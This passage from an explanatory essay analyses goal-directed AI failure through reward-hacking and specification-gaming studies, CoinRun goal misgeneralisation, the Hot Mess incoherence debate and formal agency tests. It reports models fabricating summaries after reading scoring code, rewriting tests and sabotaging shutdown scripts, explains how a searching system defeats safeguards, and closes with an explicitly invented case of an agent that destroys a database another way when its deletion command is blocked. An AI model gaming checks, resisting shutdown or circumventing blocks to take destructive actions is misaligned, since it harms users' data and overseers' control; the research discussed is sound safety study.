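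An agent that always fails gets a perfect score on the measure, so the score does not show whether the consistent behaviour is good. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals its user did not intend.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models for consistency and correctness together. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

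The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict measure. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100 per cent. These models could evidently do the tasks but sometimes failed, unlike Claude Opus 5.5 on its 20 satellite questions. A second attempt would help more here, if someone could tell which answer was right.

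Everyday users are unlikely to see exactly these figures. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so it contains more questions that models find difficult than an ordinary day's requests would. Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a user who never sends a picture would avoid most of those errors. Zhao regards such benchmarks as closer to a search for faults than to an estimate of how often a user will meet one. They are good evidence that models fail unpredictably on easy questions, but how often this happens to a particular person is something they show only weakly.

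### Many steps in a row

Small error rates matter more for agents, which may take a hundred steps to complete a task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the task needs every step to succeed, the chance of completing it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, the agent could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

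Rojas applies this reasoning to the scores on Humanity's First Exam and points out that a model that is right 96 to 98 per cent of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 96 per cent, the chance of completing every step correctly falls below half after 17 steps, and at 98 per cent after 35. These figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not predict how any agent will perform, because the benchmark consists of single questions and an agent's steps may be easier or harder.

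The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. If an agent instead gets every step right on 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong on the other, its success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but it also completes 99 per cent of its tasks. Clustered errors, which limit the benefit of repetition, therefore make long tasks more likely to succeed than the figure of 37 per cent suggests. But the success rate per step may fall as a session goes on. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had produced invented facts and hostile replies. Rabanser and colleagues read this as an admission that the chatbot's reliability declined over a session.

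The other assumption is that mistakes are never corrected. A coding agent can run tests after each change, find that something has broken and try again. If it makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but corrects nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises to about 90 per cent.

That recovery rate is an average over very different mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, which takes seconds to correct, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. PocketOS's agent could have retried a failed test any number of times, but it could not undo the deletion.

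## Goal-directed failure

The damage caused by a step like the PocketOS deletion does not explain why the agent took it. A failure is goal-directed only if it meets two conditions. First, the system selected the harmful step because it served an objective, so if someone had blocked that step, the system would have selected another that served the same objective, if it could find one. Second, the objective differs from what people wanted, either because it is the wrong one or because it leaves out something they cared about.

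### Fixed paths and fixed ends

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way. He has a fixed goal and can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and chance determines whether it reaches the magnet.

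James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind. The definition of goal-directed failure uses the contrast but leaves out that conclusion, so it can apply to machines whether or not they have minds.

A thermostat is like the filings. It switches the heating on when the room is cold, but if someone shuts the radiator valve, it keeps signalling for heat and does nothing about the valve. If it is above a lamp, the lamp's warmth can keep the heating off while the rest of the house freezes, but that is the mistake of whoever put it there.

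A chess program varies its path to a win. It compares moves by where they lead, and if its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. When it loses, though, the failure is not goal-directed, because its users wanted it to win and it did not play well enough. The failure would be goal-directed if a parent wanted a gentle game to encourage a child and the program, built only to win, beat the child in ten moves.

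When a route planner sends lorries down a footpath, the failure may or may not be goal-directed. If the map wrongly lists the footpath as a road, the planner was searching for what the haulier wanted, a quick road that a lorry can use, and correcting the map solves the problem. If the map is right but the planner minimises distance without considering width, the failure is goal-directed. Deleting the footpath from the map would then make the planner send the lorries down the next short cut, which may be a farm track. This failure is also a program error, because the specification lacks a width requirement. An incident can be both because "program error" refers to where the fault is and "goal-directed failure" to how the fault leads to harm.

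If the PocketOS agent really did guess wrongly about the reach of its command, that incident was partly like the wrong map.

The definition fits most easily when an employee cuts corners. Suppose a lift inspector with a weekly quota signs forms for lifts that nobody has checked. When the manager starts asking for photographs, the inspector sends old ones. Another inspector might leave one of those lifts unsafe after misreading the manual. A clearer manual would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't stop the first inspector from signing for unchecked lifts.

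### Wrong objectives and gamed scores

The simplest way to give a system an unwanted objective is to state it wrongly, as the route planner's designers did. People often cannot measure what they want, so they choose something measurable that usually goes with it. A short route is usually a good one, so a planner that pursues short routes will work well until the shortest route includes a footpath.

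Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The score may fairly measure honest work, but there is also some way to raise it without doing the work. Developers encounter this when they train language models by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so it can strengthen a trick as readily as a real solution.

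*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, which resembles the lift inspector's situation, it is the last day of the quarter and the model has too few valid sales to meet its quota. It can meet the quota only by recording invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or a sale at too large a discount.

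In another setting, the model has to complete a list of tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the scoring code, which checked only the format of answers, and then made up a summary in the right format.

All the leading models in the study gamed the score at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, in which developers had made the later model from the earlier one with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed the score more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

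Models differ widely in how often they reward hack. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reward hacking is therefore common but not inevitable, at least on that benchmark's tasks.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses a video game called CoinRun.

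The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched what the researchers wanted. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still got past the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

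In training, going right and going for the coin had always led to the same place, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent could also have learned to head for the end wall, so the researchers tested it on levels where it could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

Unlike reward hacking, this failure earns a low score. A model that invents a summary gets the points, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the only thing that would have earned it any. It also differs from a lack of skill, which Langosco and colleagues counted separately as runs in which the agent died or got stuck.

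In a second game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was placed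 over quite a large area in training.

Later work also showed how easily a score can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have got it slightly more often only because it was better at staying alive, not because it was going for the coin. A different training method, which let the agent keep learning on the new levels without any reward information, did teach it to go for the coin.

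In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose an agent is trained to reach cheese in mazes, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner can play perfectly in the other 999, so its average score is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible may therefore leave this agent unchanged.

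One remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. An agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that selects for high regret will keep producing such mazes until the agent learns to find the cheese. An agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable provably cannot misgeneralise badly in any maze the program could have produced. Existing training methods only approximate this minimum, and in experiments they reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

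The method also depends on producing the revealing cases and scoring them correctly, which is easy when the task is to find cheese in a maze. For PocketOS's agent, someone would have had to foresee a situation like the one on 24 April and write a scoring rule that penalised the deletion.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general proof that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals. The proof does not show how often this happens.

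### Could not, or did not try to

A system pursuing an unwanted objective can look incompetent. Ozy Brennan, in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret what it sees. Or perhaps all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case but more dangerous in the second.

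Brennan argues that many familiar failures of language models are like the hats. Models invent facts because training rewarded guesses, which are sometimes right, and did not reward "I don't know". They flatter users because the people who rated their answers tended to prefer agreement. A model can easily produce the words "I don't know" or contradict a user, so these failures do not come from a lack of ability.

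That is a good argument against treating every stupid answer as a sign of weakness, but not all of Brennan's examples are goal-directed failures. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure may just have a fixed habit, and nothing suggests it would look for another way to guess if someone prevented the first. Brennan's example of a coding model that rewrites the tests so its program passes fits better, because the model has replaced one way of passing with another.

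Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand, and a reader commenting on the essay asked why this usage wouldn't make any departure from ideal behaviour count as misalignment, even in old-fashioned buggy code. Goal-directed failure is narrower than that because it requires a system that can change its path. The clean-up script with the reversed comparison did something nobody wanted, but it would never have looked for another way to delete a volume.

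*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes between what a system can do (its capability) and what it tends to attempt (its propensity). An investigator can tell them apart by changing the incentive while keeping the difficulty the same. If a model starts admitting uncertainty once the scoring rewards it, it was already able to do so. If it still guesses, the result is unclear, because the model may be unable to tell when it is unsure.

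Errors can also be evidence of what a system is drawn to. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the square but had limited skill. The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Some of its mistakes therefore seem to have been directed towards the key.

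### Why search changes the arithmetic

A system that can look for another way to its goal needs a different kind of safety estimate from one that fails at random. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) made this point about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are. Engineers usually prepare for what the paper calls Murphy's computer, which is subject to "random errors and mistakes" (Schneier, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, 2001). A network under an opponent's control is more like Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Protocols of only a few messages contained flaws that nobody noticed for twelve years in one case and seventeen in another.

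One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its main computer was busy. It stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine put another customer's account number on his own card and withdrew that customer's money with his own PIN. Accidental damage to a strip would hardly ever produce a valid account number and leave the PIN readable, but the criminal could do it whenever he liked, and he taught others how.

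Suppose one action in a million would get past a safeguard. A system that tries 1,000 actions at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance (1 − 0.999999^1,000) of finding it. If the system instead learns after each try which half of the remaining actions contains the one that works, it needs only about 20 tries, because 20 halvings are enough to search 2^20, or 1,048,576, actions.

The saving comes from the feedback. A searcher that learns only that each try has failed can avoid repeating a try, but its chance of success in 1,000 tries is still 0.1 per cent. Many real cases lie between these extremes. A lock with two dials of 1,000 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief needs at most 2,000 tries. Similarly, if two independent safeguards each stop 999 random actions in 1,000, only one random action in a million gets past both, but a searcher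 that can test them separately may defeat one and then the other.

The figure of 20 tries also assumes that the flaw exists and stays where it is, that the searcher can divide the possibilities in half with each try, that the feedback is accurate, and that nobody stops the search. If the feedback on each try is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it is right on all 20 is 82 per cent. A safeguard that locks after three failures, or alerts a person after the first, may end the search before the twentieth try.

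A language model can use error messages as feedback, and what it learned in training can tell it where to look first, though nobody should expect it to halve a million possibilities neatly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the solution to a word game in a file and let three models play ten games in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. A random failure would not become nearly certain after happening once. The researchers counted any opening of the file as cheating, so some of the first cases may have been innocent browsing. In related games, though, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

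A failure rate measured in ordinary use, unlike the Miller–Rabin bound, can therefore be far too low for a system that searches.

### Is "objective" only a manner of speaking?

Some researchers distrust all talk of what a model is trying to do. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals by AI systems, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and may have seen sentences that weren't there. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced 16 signs in a row, but they were repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace, who ran the project, found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming, but they want researchers to test simpler explanations and avoid mental language that the evidence does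 not support.

The definition of goal-directed failure is compatible with much of this criticism because it does not depend on whether the system has an inner life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) allows for "as-if" descriptions of goals and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. People who take this stance predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, without assuming anything about what the system really is.

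James gives an old example from physiology. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Physiologists disagreed about whether a spinal cord could be conscious, but they could predict the movement of the left foot without settling the question. The definition does not require malice either, and the CoinRun agent fits it without any hostility toward the coin.

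It is hard to tell which objective a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, they are unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, and several combinations may predict the same behaviour. A system may not even have one consistent objective. The CoinRun agent was trained alongside a second network that estimated how well it was doing. That network gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, but the agent kept going right.

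Evidence from inside a model can narrow the possibilities. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with the recovered map and plans. Calling the model goal-directed is therefore more than a manner of speaking here, although the evidence comes from one small model on a simple task, with a goal the researchers had given it.

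A more serious rival explanation is that the model has learned a routine. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that when leaked answers were removed from coding tasks, every model except Claude Opus 4.8 tried other ways to get them. Gui calls this a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence. The definition predicts that a model will try another route, but a model could also do so because it learned in training to try those routes one after another.

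Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether gaming a score is impulsive or deliberate by varying how much the models reasoned. More reasoning might give a model the chance to reconsider an impulse, but it might make deliberate gaming more frequent. All six models gamed the score more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed it as much or more with no reasoning at all.

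If a model is pursuing an objective, it selects steps for their results and should sometimes get past an obstacle unlike any in its training in a way that nobody taught it, whereas a failure that is a habit should stop at that obstacle. Formal tests of agency try to measure this difference.

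## Tests that tell the three apart

An investigator with a copy of the system can run the same task again to see whether the failure recurs. The investigator can also change the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with it, as it should if the system has an objective and not just a habit.

### Running the task again

Repeating the task many times separates systematic failures from random ones. Before each run, the investigator restores the files, permissions and instructions to their state before the failure. A few runs are seldom enough, because ten runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, and thirty that it is below about 10 per cent.

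In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used such reruns to measure whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess", taking actions that further no goal. The idea goes back to a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that entities tend to become less coherent as they become smarter, and that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is therefore unlikely.

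The measurement rests on a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A program that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, and its average squared error is 4. A program that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias, but its variance and average squared error are both 4. A third program that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average answer of 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4, and its average squared error is their sum, 13.

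Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 for the program that always answers 12, 1 for the one that alternates between 8 and 12, and 4/13 (about 0.31) for the last program.

Multiple-choice answers have no average, so the researchers combined a model's answers to a question into one central probability distribution over the options. Bias then depends on how far that distribution is from the right answer, and variance on how far the individual answers are from that distribution. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed on each run and compared the record with one in which every test passed.

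### What the Hot Mess experiments found

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

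Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding tasks, for every model and every kind of task. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also split each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

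Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In these models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

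Averaging the probabilities from groups of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size but left bias unchanged. Averaging can't help when an agent deletes a database, because the first attempt has already deleted it.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that an AI might still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that people trained it to pursue, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

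### The critics and the reply

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary speech, an incoherent person is muddled and gets little done. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 is almost always right and has a measured incoherence of 0.999, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0. Even the deliberate pursuit of one goal can produce variable behaviour, as when a good poker player bluffs at random to win. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence"; the current version uses "error-incoherence".

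They also argued that the experiments leave the conclusion open. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a question, while a longer one can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model. The small models that imitated a descent had high bias because they lacked skill. Nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different goal, so their falling bias is little evidence about wrong goals.

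Sohl-Dickstein replied that parts of the blog post had been sloppy, and the researchers revised it to make clear that they had measured the make-up of the errors, not their number. But he defended the research, arguing that developers already work hard to reduce the total error and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. If they are mostly variance, an unwanted goal will at least differ between copies of a model and from moment to moment. A system that schemed against its users would show bias, because it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. He also trusts trends measured in today's models more than thought experiments about future ones.

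The point about scheming holds only if the system schemes during the measurement. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals may behave well when that serves those goals. Its answers would then show neither bias nor much variance.

A more damaging criticism came in October 2026. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what the measure does when each answer is a single letter, as in the main experiments on model size. For one question, incoherence is then approximately

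(1 − m) / (1 − g)

where m is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the right one. If the most common answer is the right one, m equals g and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model slips. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible incoherence. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, gets (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125.

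The coding measure has a similar property. If a task has one test and the agent's pass rate on it is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p. Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore equal to the pass rate. An agent that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes once in ten has an incoherence of 0.1, though both have a variance of 0.09.

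So incoherence can rise with model size just because larger models are right more often. Graham and colleagues remeasured three model families on hard general-knowledge questions, using four simpler measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This removes most of the support for the claim that larger language models become more erratic. The finding about long reasoning is better supported, because the longer and shorter answers to the same question were about equally accurate, but the other explanation for it remains possible.

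Answers can also vary between runs for harmless reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a model with no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment that offered GPT-4o a neutral option in a series of forced choices, and it chose that option every time. To exclude such cases, they wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers and asked each model every question 20 times. A second model then sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Leading models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on examples of insecure code from earlier research averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. A single answer from that model about its goals would be poor evidence of any goal, because the next answer might contradict it.

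### What repetition cannot show

Even a perfect measure of bias and variance can't distinguish a program error from a goal-directed failure. The missile program with y[i] in place of y[j] fails on the same radar echoes every time, and the CoinRun agent runs past the coin every time. Both failures are pure bias, but only the agent was plausibly pursuing a goal.

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people intended. This division helps locate the fault, but either gap could come from a fixed rule or from an objective.

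Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. In Roth and colleagues' word games, models often needed several attempts to find the hidden solution. An investigator who ran a single game many times, wiping the model's memory after each run, might see cheating in some runs but not others and attribute the difference to chance. But "random" and "systematic" describe whether a failure recurs, while "goal-directed" describes how it comes about, so a failure can be both random and goal-directed.

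### Changing the situation

If a system keeps taking a harmful step, an investigator can test whether the step serves a suspected goal in two ways. One is to block the step and see whether the system looks for another way to reach the goal, as it should if the failure is goal-directed. The other is to leave the step available but make it useless for that goal. A system with the goal should then stop taking the step, while one that follows a fixed rule should continue.

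Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test in the grid experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. When the model needed the key to open a locked door blocking its route, it collected the key in every run. Evidently it collected keys mostly to open the door. The researchers suggest that it also picked up useless keys because it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

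It also matters that the model does not react to just any change. The researchers rotated and mirrored their ordinary grids and swapped the start with the goal. These changes left the difficulty the same, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well the model moved.

Changing an instruction can show which goal a system has. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which models working through a series of problems were also instructed to let themselves be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. When other researchers later made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage largely disappeared. This is what one would expect if the models were trying to finish their work and had misjudged which instruction came first, whereas models trying to preserve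 themselves should have kept resisting.

A system that fails to adapt may still have the goal, but not have noticed the change or not know another route. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves were correct on that map. The model had often misread the maze but moved correctly given that reading. A system may also adapt without having the goal, if it learned in training to try one route after another, so the test should use an unfamiliar obstacle.

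### Dennett's stance and the goal invented afterwards

In Dennett's intentional stance, we predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict from physics and what the thing is made of. If the intentional stance predicts well, that success also justifies talking about goals.

Anyone can make up a goal after the fact to explain a failure. Someone could say that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground, or that the clean-up script deleted the database because it wanted that database gone. The problem is worse with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model in a plain conversation does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, observers have no separate actions to help them tell which statement it believes. An agent that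 runs commands gives observers more evidence, but they can still make up a goal to fit whatever it ran.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, the stone is better described by physics than by a goal. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives these examples and then turns the comparison between the two kinds of description into a calculation.

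### Goals against rules

In this framework, a "device" is a system that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one the observer describes by the goal it pursues. The test case is a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons.

They first list the possible rules. A rule gives the next move for every combination of the last move and the kind of square in front of the triangle. With four possible last moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 combinations, and so 4^24 rules, or more than a hundred trillion. Then they list the possible goals, which are the four balloons. A triangle with a goal takes a shortest path to its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake.

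The next step is to calculate how probable the observed moves are under each description. D is the average probability that the rules give to those moves, and A is the average that the goals give. The averages allow for different rates of mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Averaging over the rules prevents the observer from choosing one to suit the path after seeing it. There are so many rules that the best one could often fit closely, but any single rule makes up only a tiny part of the average.

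When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the rules as under the goals. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the goals. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, its path was still nearly 100,000 times as probable under the goals, so something can count as an agent even if it moves inefficiently.

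For 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability of a device, although neither description predicted the path well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have predicted it slightly better than either. The calculation compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can favour one when both are poor.

The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. On one path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The goal-based description was far more probable if the observer allowed for a change of goal, but the rule-based description was more probable if the observer did not. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They hold, as Dennett does, that every physical system can be described in either way, and they use the probability to measure how much sense each description makes.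 This answers the objection as long as the observer lists the goals before seeing the path.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Even when a goal correctly predicts what a system did, the match may be an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way".

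Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, the chance is 0.3, so it goes right.

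So far, the mouse might be looking for cheese or might always turn right. The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. Next, the experimenter puts the cheese back mostly on the right and changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four. The best way to reach the cheese is now to set off to the left, which a mouse that wants cheese will do. A mouse that always turns right will keep setting off to the right in both tests.

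The experimenter can also test what the mouse wants for its own sake by making its position no longer affect whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If it still tries to get to the right-hand square, it had some other reason to be there.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The experimenter varies one part of the system or its surroundings at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which parts respond. They prove that the procedure correctly identifies the system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, the most demanding of which are that the system learns of each change and always responds in the best way. Real systems meet neither assumption fully, so the results will suggest what the decisions and goals are without proving it.

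By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designer would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because these are fixed once training ends, and only retraining would adapt them to a world in which their actions had different effects. On this account, the agency in CoinRun lies largely in the training.

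A language model's weights are also fixed during use, but the harness keeps sending it new text, including error messages. The model can therefore detect that an action has stopped working and do something else on the next step, but whether it does so has to be tested by experiment.

Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an elaboration of Dennett's stance. It deals better with goals invented after the fact, because an investigator who predicts what a system with a given goal will do once its route to that goal is closed can be wrong.

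### The three deletions

The clean-up script, the classifier and the coding agent can each delete the same database. Suppose an investigator rebuilds PocketOS's systems as they were on 24 April, with copies of the data, and tests all three. Every figure in the table is invented.

| Situation (invented results) | Script | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task again | Deletes in 100 of 100 runs | Deletes in 11 of 100,000 runs | Deletes in 64 of 100 runs |
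| Deletion command blocked | Never tries another way | Never tries another way | Destroys the data another way in 51 of 100 runs |
| Deletion brings no benefit | Deletes in 100 of 100 runs | Deletes in 9 of 100,000 runs | Deletes in 4 of 100 runs |
| Instructions say which volume is live | Deletes in 100 of 100 runs | Deletes in 10 of 100,000 runs | Deletes in 47 of 100 runs |

Repetition shows that the script's failure is systematic and that the classifier's is random and rare. It does not show whether the agent's failure comes from a habit or a goal, because a habit that the model falls into about two times in three would give the same 64 deletions as a goal that it pursues about two times in three. If each run counts as one test, the incoherence is 0 for the script, nearly 1 for the classifier and 0.36 for the agent. The agent's figure reflects only the 36 runs in which it left the database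 alone.

Blocking the command tells the three apart. The script reports an error and ends. The classifier keeps producing labels, the only thing it can do. In about half its runs, the agent overwrites the files on the volume or rebuilds the whole environment from scratch, either of which also removes the credential mismatch.

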